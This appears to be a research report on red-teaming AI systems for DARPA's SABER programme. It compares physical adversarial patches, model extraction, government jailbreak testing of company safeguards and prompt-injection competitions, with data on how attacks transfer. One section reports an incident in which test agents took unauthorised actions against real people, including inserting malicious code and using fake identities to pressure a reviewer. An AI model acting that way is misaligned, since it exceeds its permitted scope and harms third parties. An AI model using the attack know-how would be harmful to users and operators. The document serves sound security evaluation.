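Changing the detector weakened the attack more than changing the distance, weather or viewing angle. This is probably largely because the researchers designed the pattern using 20,000 simulated images from many angles and distances, but only one detector. The attack was weakest at ground level, where the tires and other parts without camouflage were in view.

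These figures probably understate the effect of real scenes. Liang and colleagues also printed the camouflage on 1:24 scale models and found real conditions harder than the simulation. Liu and colleagues' results fell by 9 to 11 percentage points when they moved from simulation to their scale model, which they attribute to differences between simulated and real scenes. The drop was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar detectors, so a better surrogate model would not have prevented it in that experiment.

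The Jeep experiment suggests the opposite, since physical conditions made RAND's patches fail even though RAND had full knowledge of the detectors. But the drone filmed the Jeep from up to about 120 meters away, and the patches covered only part of it, whereas the simulated cars were at most 40 meters from the camera and had camouflage over much of their surface. At short range, not knowing the target model may be the larger problem for a red team, but the camera's ability to record the pattern becomes more important as the distance grows.

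Designing a patch through a real camera may help with both problems. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), researchers designed patches against Faster R-CNN and tried them on other detectors. Patches designed and tested digitally reduced the detectors' confidence by 39.1 percent on average, while those designed and tested in a physical setup reduced it by 52.4 percent. The settings differed, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of the camera, but they suggest that a surrogate with the target's cameras could help SABER's patch designers even if it ran the wrong model.

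### Printed signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs fooled one car's camera system, but a test on one car could not show how general the weakness was. In the hardest published test, Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published methods on the complete commercial systems of four recent car models from major brands (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). They designed stickers to hide stop signs and speed limit signs, using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and knew nothing about the cars' software.

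The team drove each car toward the signs on a rooftop parking deck on sunny afternoons, checking the light with a meter. One car could recognize both kinds of sign and the others only one, so each method had ten combinations of surrogate, car and sign. The team repeated every combination three times and got the same result each time for a given combination.

| Method | Success on its own surrogate | Transfer reported in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
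|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Overall, 2 of 30 combinations (6.7 percent) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The method that had transferred best between research models never worked on a car. A performer that tests its patches on a few public detectors could be badly misled about which patch to take to the field.

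Part of the difference may come from software around the detector. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, even if it disappears for a minute. A sticker therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If it has a 95 percent chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it has only a 60 percent chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. Some attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90 percent in earlier papers fell to 6.6 percent or less once the researchers accounted for this memory, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

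Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, however. The car without memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while both successes were against a car that has memory for stop signs. The carmakers' models and training data probably also matter, but nobody outside the companies can separate their effects.

The low speed of the test may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so covering the last 50 meters took about 22 seconds. At 25 miles per hour it would take less than 5 seconds, so the stickers would have to work for much less time.

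SABER's ground vehicle could have a similar memory, because it builds a map of its surroundings. If one clear view of a rock is enough to add it to the map, a patch that hides the rock most of the time will not help the red team, but a patch that makes flat ground look like a rock may need to work only once. General information about how long the vehicle retains what it detects would help the team choose between the two patches.

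### Copies trained on the target's own answers

A performer that has neither a government-supplied surrogate nor good public data can try to train a surrogate on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016. Researchers call this model extraction. The surrogate can reproduce some of the target's behavior even if the attacker never sees the target's training data.

Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, tested adversarial patches in a mock store where cameras identify the products customers take. They compared patches made on ordinary surrogates with patches made on a shadow model, a copy trained on the store detector's outputs. The shadow model's patches succeeded more often, but attackers without direct access to the detector were still at a disadvantage.

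In a separate white-box test, Na and colleagues measured how much it helps to know a much simpler fact, the color of the product that a patch should imitate. Patches that started from that color reached their final performance after about 86 rounds of training, compared with 140 for patches that started from gray. Their final success rate was no higher, at about 24 percent against 26 percent.

How long it takes to extract a model depends on what the team can observe. Suppose copying SABER's ground vehicle model takes 8,000 observations, about the number of samples JPL used to train its own off-road model. A team that could read the model's output ten times a second would collect them in 13 minutes, though it would have to drive much longer to get varied scenes. A team that could see only whether the vehicle slowed down would get perhaps one observation per run. At ten runs a day, it would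 need more than two years, and each observation would contain much less information than a full map of the terrain.

SABER's red team will have no back-and-forth with the blue team, so extraction may be impractical unless the organizers grant the red team black-box access to the model. If they do, they should count its queries, because with the same access, a team that has sent 50 images has barely begun to copy the model, while one that has sent 50,000 may have an excellent surrogate.

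The US military is also working on extraction to test its own models. In 2026, Concurrent Technologies Corporation, a Pennsylvania company, announced a project with the Robotics Research Center at West Point, the US Army's academy. According to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz, they are building an AI Security Assessment Tool around a "model-stealing pipeline", assembled from code the company wrote for earlier projects. The partners want to learn which architectures and training methods are most vulnerable and how well defenses protect models against theft.

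The announcement included no results. DARPA told SABER's bidders to budget for trips to West Point, but there is no public sign that the tool is part of SABER. A government team could still use a similar tool before a test to find out how many queries it takes to make a useful copy of the target, then set the red team's query limit accordingly.

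## What AI companies tell US, British and EU government testers

A government that wants to attack a company's language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has to ask the company for anything ordinary customers can't get. DARPA can set the terms of SABER because it pays for the exercise and organizes the teams. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't set terms for OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have to negotiate with the companies, which can refuse.

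CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after their release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Britain's AISI also depends on voluntary cooperation. The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that it had tested over 30 models by October 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

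### What the testers received

Anthropic and OpenAI published the most detailed public accounts on the same day in September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI and AISI attacked the company's Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that detect jailbreaks, prompts that get an AI model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers two other tests. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

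| | Anthropic's classifiers (CAISI and AISI) | ChatGPT Agent's security (CAISI) | OpenAI's biological safeguards (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities, internal reports, detailed content policy | Not mentioned | Details of the safeguards' design, internal policy on biological misuse |
| Versions without safeguards | A range from unprotected to fully protected | Not mentioned | Models with some guardrails removed, and single safeguards switched off |
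| Early versions | Several early classifiers | Early access to the product | Unreleased prototypes of the safeguards |
| Inside views | The classifiers' scores, live | Not mentioned | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations |
| Repeated access | Successive versions, with daily contact in critical phases | Before and after release | May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week |

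Neither company mentions sharing a model's weights, so the testers were probably a well-informed gray-box team under the definitions used for SABER. They still had far more help than DARPA has promised its contractors.

Some of these items define success for the testers. Anthropic gave the testers the specific requests its models should refuse and the criteria for judging an answer. Without that list, a team could spend a week getting the model to say something the company never meant to forbid. The list also directs the team's attention, much as a strike list does in a Pentagon cyber test.

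A version without safeguards also helps testers score jailbreaks, because it provides a baseline that the public model alone can't. Both companies supplied "helpful-only" models, which lack some or all of the usual refusals. If such a model scores 80 out of 100 on a set of dangerous questions and a jailbroken version of the public model scores 32, the jailbreak has got past the safeguards but recovered only 40 percent of the model's performance, perhaps because disguising the questions to get them past the classifier also made them harder for the model to answer.

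Testers can also practice on the unprotected model. Anthropic describes testers developing attacks on it first, then refining them against progressively stronger defenses. An early classifier is also a surrogate for the one the company will release, and attacks that work on it may not work after a redesign. Anthropic gave the testers each new version, so they could check whether their attacks still worked.

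Classifier scores help testers because a blocked attempt otherwise reveals very little. Suppose the classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5. If a change of wording lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.70, the tester knows the change helped, but a customer would see two identical refusals.

### What the companies credit to the information

Anthropic says that deeper access let the testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. It says the documents helped them identify the areas most worth testing, and the live scores helped them refine their attacks. The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests, including some tailored to the company's defenses. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, which works on many different harmful requests. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching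 the flaw.

But Anthropic does not say which item made it possible to find any given vulnerability. Testers who tailored an attack to a defense presumably knew something about that defense, and the documents are one likely source. They could also have learned a good deal from many blocked attempts.

OpenAI is somewhat more specific about AISI's biological tests. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI says that non-public tools and information made the work more efficient. It also says that some of the failures would have been much harder to find for a malicious user without AISI's access and expertise. This is the most useful statement in either account because it shows that AISI's findings can't all be taken as failures a malicious user would find as easily.

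The benefit of early access is less clear in the ChatGPT Agent test. OpenAI says early access helped CAISI understand the system's architecture. CAISI later found two vulnerabilities in the released product and at first thought an attacker could not exploit them. After more analysis, it combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the AI reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

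The early access may have helped, but the extra time did too. A team with a fixed deadline might have stopped at the first conclusion and reported two harmless bugs. OpenAI credits CAISI's mix of cybersecurity and machine learning skills, and says CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The companies had reasons to present the tests favorably, since generous access makes a company look open and a long list of repaired flaws makes its product look safer. The institutes have said little that would let anyone check the companies' accounts, and both need the companies' goodwill to get the next model. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and calls this access necessary for the work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to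 Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' own posts for the concrete improvements.

A more basic problem is that no uninformed team tested the same systems in parallel. The government testers differed from outside hackers in their skill, time and contact with engineers, as well as in what they knew. Anthropic's public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can't provide the missing comparison because they attract different people working under different conditions. The accounts make it likely that information helped, but estimating how much would take a controlled experiment that varied only the testers' knowledge.

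CAISI and AISI could have roughly compared testing with and without the documents for little extra work. Each could have spent its first two weeks on the public product, recorded what it found, and then opened the documents. The uninformed stage has to come first, as in SABER. One team could also have worked without the documents for longer than the other, although differences in skill between the teams could easily hide the documents' effect.

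The target also kept changing. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. This process is good for repairing safeguards, but it makes their strength hard to measure, because finding few attacks in the final month could mean either that the safeguards had improved or that the testers had run out of ideas. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags.

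Those flags help estimate how many accounts an ordinary attacker would need. OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts so AISI could keep trying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI bans an account after 10 flagged messages and an attack takes 400 of them. An outsider would need 40 accounts, and OpenAI would have 40 chances to notice a pattern. AISI's logs should contain the real count of flags. Publishing it would help readers much more than the number of vulnerabilities.

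The calculation fails if the attacker can develop the attack on a stand-in, because they then set off no flags at OpenAI until the final attempts. How much protection the bans provide therefore depends on how well attacks transfer between language models.

AISI has also shown that testers can manage with less information than they had in 2025. In February 2026, it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique uses only whether the classifier flagged each attempt, not the classifier's scores. Access to scores may still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, but a company can no longer assume that hiding them will prevent this kind of attack.

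### Why testers switch safeguards off

OpenAI let AISI switch off some safeguards so that it could probe the others one at a time. Suppose a system has three layers (the model's own refusals, a filter on the user's message and a monitor on the answer), and each independently stops 90 percent of harmful requests. One harmful request in a thousand would get through all three, so testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a single failure. With two layers off, they would need about 30 attempts for the same chance of seeing the remaining layer fail.

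In practice the layers are unlikely to fail independently, since a disguise that gets past the filter may get past the monitor too. The testers also have to test the complete system because some flaws are in how the layers connect. AISI's end-to-end tests of OpenAI's products found configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, and testing any single layer would probably have missed them.

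Testers also remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses a hacking task, they can't tell whether it could have completed it. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

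Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of 10 attempts. AISI warned that its tests do not necessarily reflect what the public can use, and that the simulated network had no active defenders. It evaluated the model's cyber safeguards separately. Estimating the danger from the public product would require knowing the model's success rate without those safeguards, how often an attacker gets past them, and how much of its skill the model keeps after a jailbreak.

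Removing the safeguards has also made testing more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of hacking exercises in July with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

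It is hard to say how much the missing classifiers contributed. AISI thinks its own design choices enabled the behavior to some degree. In some runs, errors in the instructions also led the agents to believe wrongly that they had to go beyond the exercise's intended scope to solve it. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

Since then, AISI has been tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. These controls let it keep the classifiers off while limiting what an agent can reach. Companies have begun to ask for similar precautions. In August, before outsiders tested its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would give them recommended security controls for the riskier evaluations. Testers now also receive information about how to contain the target, which the 2025 accounts don't describe.

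### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, testers can work on the target itself, without needing permission or a surrogate. They can compute its gradients, retrain it to stop refusing, and run it on a closed network as often as they like. Their copy will not change between practice and test, so they avoid the retraining problem that complicates SABER's exercises.

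CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found in July 2026 that it trailed the leading US closed models in hacking ability. AISI also compared other open models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones and found that the open models were about four to seven months behind. For these comparisons, testers can download the open models but have to negotiate access to the closed ones.

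Even when testers have a model's weights, the developer may not have published the training data or explained how it taught the model to refuse, so a download may fall short of full white-box access. The developer may also sell the same model through a website with extra filters. Testers who examine only the download learn little about those filters, and testers who examine only the website may greatly underestimate what someone with the download could do.

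Tests of open models are easier to interpret, though, because AISI downloads what every attacker can download, and its advantage is mostly skill and computing power. When it tests OpenAI's safeguards with inside information, it knows more than almost any attacker. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training by a user. That attack is realistic against an open model, but against a closed one it would usually require the company's help or theft of the weights.

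### Access in late 2026

More companies have agreed to government testing since 2025. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its earlier ones. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. AISI expanded its agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026. The public descriptions do not list what testers will receive, so the 2025 accounts remain the better guide.

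*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework asks companies for design documents, versions without safeguards, or only a user account.

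AISI lost access to some models that autumn. Its director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an official told Politico the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

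The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The dispute showed that a tester's access can depend on a government that is neither the tester nor the model's owner.

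CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. If it no longer publishes, outsiders cannot check what access it had or how that access affected its results.

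Private evaluators may now see more than either government institute did in 2025. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can talk to engineers and, depending on the evaluation, receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved at different stages of training. OpenAI linked the work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that calls for independent assessments of companies. But OpenAI still chooses its evaluators, and the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or do without them.

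### What EU law requires

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives testers a legal right to access general-purpose AI models, a category that includes the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

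The Commission can request access through an API, the interface that software developers use, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request, and set a deadline. A company that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026.

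The procedure tends to produce informed testers, because the Commission has to ask for documents before a compliance check. Companies must keep technical documentation for the Commission that covers the model's architecture, training and data. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access. To find out what an uninformed attacker could do, the Commission would have to appoint outside experts and keep the documents from them.

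Article 92 does not specify what counts as adequate access. It does not mention helpful-only models, monitoring scores or switching off safeguards one at a time, though its phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover them. A company could offer an ordinary API account and argue that this satisfies the request. The Commission would then have to explain why its test needs more access.

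The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more specific. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluation, and Meta declined to sign.

Companies that follow this chapter must give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model and enough time, computing power and engineering support. Access includes the model's gradients, internal activations and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards, but only "where appropriate", which gives companies considerable room to decide what access to give. The teams should also get suitable information, such as the model's specifications, relevant training data and past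 test results. The chapter goes beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025, because gradients and activations provide much of what a white-box attacker would use.

These rules apply to independent evaluators as well as the company's own staff. The Code generally requires outside evaluation of models with systemic risk before release, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. After release, companies should give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code also requires that tests match what realistic attackers could get out of the model. An evaluator with gradients and an unprotected model has much better access than most of these attackers, so its report should state which results depend on that access.

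## An attack competition and transfer between language models

When CAISI and AISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in 2025, the companies told them a great deal about the targets. Both institutes also worked on a competition in which hundreds of people attacked AI agents without knowing which model they were attacking. An agent is a language model that acts for its user, for example by sorting email or changing code. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarizes the results, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports them in full.

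Gray Swan, a company that hosts attack competitions and sells AI security tools, ran the event. AISI and several AI companies sponsored it, and CAISI advised on the scoring and analysis. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan released the results in March 2026. In all, 464 people made 271,588 unique attempts, and 8,648 succeeded.

The 13 targets were Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, two Amazon Nova models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL 235B and Meta's SecAlign 70B. Most now have successors, so the success rates are dated, but the comparison between models is still useful.

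### What the entrants knew

In all 41 scenarios, entrants attempted agent hijacking (also called indirect prompt injection), which CAISI had used against ChatGPT Agent. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the entrant controls the text of one marketing message. To succeed, the entrant has to make the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary.

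Entrants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and see where their text would go. They knew the exact action the agent had to take. They could also see which tools the agent had already used, but not the full definitions of its tools.

Entrants knew almost nothing about the models. Gray Swan gave each model a random alias, different for each entrant, so that nobody could pick a target by its reputation or look up its known weaknesses. But entrants could query every model and read its replies, so they had black-box access, along with excellent information about the task.

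In most scenarios, attacks were scored in two ways: a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. Entrants could try an attack, read the reply and revise the attack before asking for a judgment. The interface then displayed their scores. Gray Swan's general rules as of June 2025 required people to write attacks by hand and barred them from sharing attacks before the prizes were awarded, unless a competition had other rules.

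### How often the attacks worked

Entrants successfully attacked every model at least once. Overall, 3.2 percent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was highest against agents that use tools such as email or shopping services (4.8 percent), followed by agents that operate a computer screen (3.1 percent) and agents that write code (2.5 percent).

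These rates count attempts that entrants never submitted for judging as failures. Entrants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8 percent of those submissions succeeded. Comparing this competition with another test requires knowing which of the two rates the other test uses.

An earlier and larger Gray Swan competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had a similar overall attack success rate. It ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, and also let entrants attack the agents directly in conversation. According to Gray Swan (2025), entrants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymous models and succeeded 62,000 times, or 3.4 percent of the time.

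An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate of each one. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes more recent benchmark figures from Anthropic. Attackers had a 0.2 percent chance of beating Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0 percent chance within 15. They had a 20.0 percent chance of beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts.

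### Which attacks carried over

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The table groups some of the results by the model each attack originally succeeded against.

| Model the attack had beaten | Attacks rerun | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

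Successful attacks usually transferred from robust models to weaker ones, but rarely from weak models to the most robust. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses, which many models share.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also found, in agents that use websites, that attacks transferred more often when they had worked on a more robust model. Of the tasks on which an attack hijacked GPT-5, an average of 82.5 percent also led to a hijack on another model. For DeepSeek-R1, which was less robust, the average was 39.1 percent.

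Some of this asymmetry arises simply because one model is more vulnerable than the other. Suppose someone tries the same 100 attacks on two models, and 10 beat the robust model while 50 beat the weak one. If all 10 are among the 50, transfer is 100 percent from robust to weak and 20 percent from weak to robust. If the two sets overlap only as much as expected by chance, they share five attacks, and the rates are 50 percent and 10 percent. The ratio is five to one in both cases because five times as many attacks beat the weak model. An asymmetry alone is therefore not evidence that the attacks on the robust model were better.

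No model in the competition was vulnerable to more than 53 percent of the full collection of attacks, but at least one was vulnerable to 81 percent of the attacks that had succeeded against Opus. Those attacks may have been better, or they may have come from easier scenarios, since entrants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Comparing attacks within those 13 scenarios would help separate the two explanations.

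Two other things could have distorted the transfer rates. Only 44 attacks came from Opus, so its row in the table is much less precise than Qwen's. Entrants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so an attack credited with beating one model may have been developed on a different one.

An attack often failed when rerun on the same model it had already worked on. The rerun success rate was at least 50 percent for the Claude and GPT models, about the same as for the weaker models. A transfer rate of 44 percent is therefore better than it looks, because the highest realistic rate is well below 100 percent.

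### Practicing on a copy of a different model

A team that expects only a few tries at the target should practice on a model at least as robust as the target, if it can get one. But the models a team can download and keep were generally among the less robust ones in the competition. A team that practiced only on Qwen could have 276 working attacks and find that none works on Opus. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, explains that Gray Swan published 95 of the attacks on Qwen because they had not transferred to any closed model, which made them safe to release.

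The team could use a robust closed model as its surrogate through an ordinary customer account. The team would have no access to gradients and could not freeze the model's version, and the company might ban the account for sending suspicious messages.

Finding successful attacks also takes more attempts on a robust surrogate. At the competition's success rates, 2,000 attempts would produce about 10 successes on Opus and 170 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If between 44 and 81 percent of the Opus attacks carry over to the target, the team would have four to eight that work. It would get as many from Gemini if only 3 to 5 percent carried over. Gemini, the weaker surrogate, could then be the better choice for a team allowed hundreds of tries at the target, because the team could test all 170 attacks and keep the few that work. A team with only three tries would do better with the 10 Opus attacks, because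 each is more likely to carry over.

### When transfer failed

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks they had optimized on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, did not transfer to GPT-5. They attacked agents that handle email, banking, travel and team messages, using 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. GPT-5 was not immune, since an automated method that could query it directly succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

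The comparison also shows that more access does not guarantee a better attack. On Qwen3-4B, a method that used the model's gradients succeeded 24.1 percent of the time, while one that used only its replies succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to unstable optimization within a reasonable computing budget. They also tested attacks made without knowing the user's exact task, and these did at least as well as attacks tailored to a known task. The detailed task information that Gray Swan's entrants received may therefore have helped them less than it seems.

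Hofer and colleagues' experiment differed from the competition in several ways. They practiced on models with about four billion parameters, while the competition's Qwen model had 235 billion. They used a computer to optimize their attacks for a particular model, whereas people wrote the competition's attacks and could move between 13 models. GPT-5 is also fairly robust, so weak transfer from a small open model is roughly what one would expect from the competition's results.

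Whether a jailbreak transfers probably depends a great deal on the attack method. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven jailbreak methods, using Qwen3-8B as the surrogate and the same two closed targets for each. Jailbreaks from GCG, the gradient method that Hofer and colleagues also used, worked 2.0 percent of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's own method reached 64.0 and 71.3 percent. Researchers have an interest in showing that their method beats the others, and jailbreaking a chatbot differs from hijacking an agent. But a difference this large, with the surrogate and targets held constant, means that a failed transfer is weak evidence against a surrogate unless the team has tried more than one method on it.

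An attack that a team develops on its own surrogate sometimes also works on stronger models. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested attacks prepared on a surrogate coding agent against agents running other language models. On tasks involving one popular software library, the attacks succeeded 97.9 percent of the time against an agent running GPT-5.5. Agents with more capable models were more susceptible, but for another library the success rate was below 25 percent on several agents.

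One possible reason is that a coding agent is supposed to obey the rule files in a project, so a more capable model may follow a malicious rule more reliably. Such an attack doesn't have to overcome the safety training that makes some models robust. If so, the advice to practice on the most robust model available applies mainly when an attack has to overcome the target's resistance.

### A crowd and a small informed team

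A competition can estimate low success rates that a small team might miss. If each attempt on Opus has an independent 0.5 percent chance of working, a team with time for 500 attempts has about an 8 percent chance of seeing them all fail. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus. They also attacked many models under the same conditions, which is hard for a team that has negotiated access to only one company's product.

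The 50 most active entrants, though, accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. One entrant contributed an entire family of 63 near-identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that entrant, the competition might not have produced its most widely applicable attack.

Failures are harder to interpret. In June 2026, after 6,000 attempts had failed in a public challenge, the programmer Willison (2026) warned that this guaranteed nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. That many failures in a row suggest a success rate below about 0.05 percent for similar attempts, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of attempt.

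Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, because real attackers would know less about the conversation and the available tools. This is reasonable with respect to information, but successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate until the end, so entrants showed no sign of running out of attacks, and a well-funded attacker could add automated tools. Gray Swan turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made the rates too high, since Kimi K2, the only model compared both ways, was somewhat more vulnerable without it.

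An informed team can examine parts of a system that the competition left out. Gray Swan asked companies to switch off their external filters, fixed where the malicious text would go, and gave the agent a single turn to respond. Entrants therefore could not find a flaw in how a filter connects to a model, as AISI did at OpenAI, or build an attack over several turns. A team that can talk to the engineers can also find out why an attack failed and test the repair.

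CAISI and AISI receive the complete competition data, so their small teams can begin the next test with thousands of attacks that have worked on at least one model. The AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on the open models, and can train against them. An old attack may therefore fail on a new model only because the developer has already trained against it.

### What applies to SABER

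DARPA told bidders that language models and foundation models (large general-purpose models) were outside SABER's scope, though it said experience attacking language models probably had "some relevance". SABER's manager, Bastian, made a similar distinction in an interview with AFCEA, saying that industry red teams were working on generative AI, not classic machine learning.

The competition's transfer rates can't predict how well a patch will carry over from a surrogate to a drone. Dziemian and colleagues explain the direction of transfer by how models follow instructions and resist attacks through safety training, but the model on a SABER vehicle processes sensor data and has neither instructions nor safety training. Practicing on the most robust detector may therefore not help a performer. For vision models, gradient alignment is a better-supported guide to transfer.

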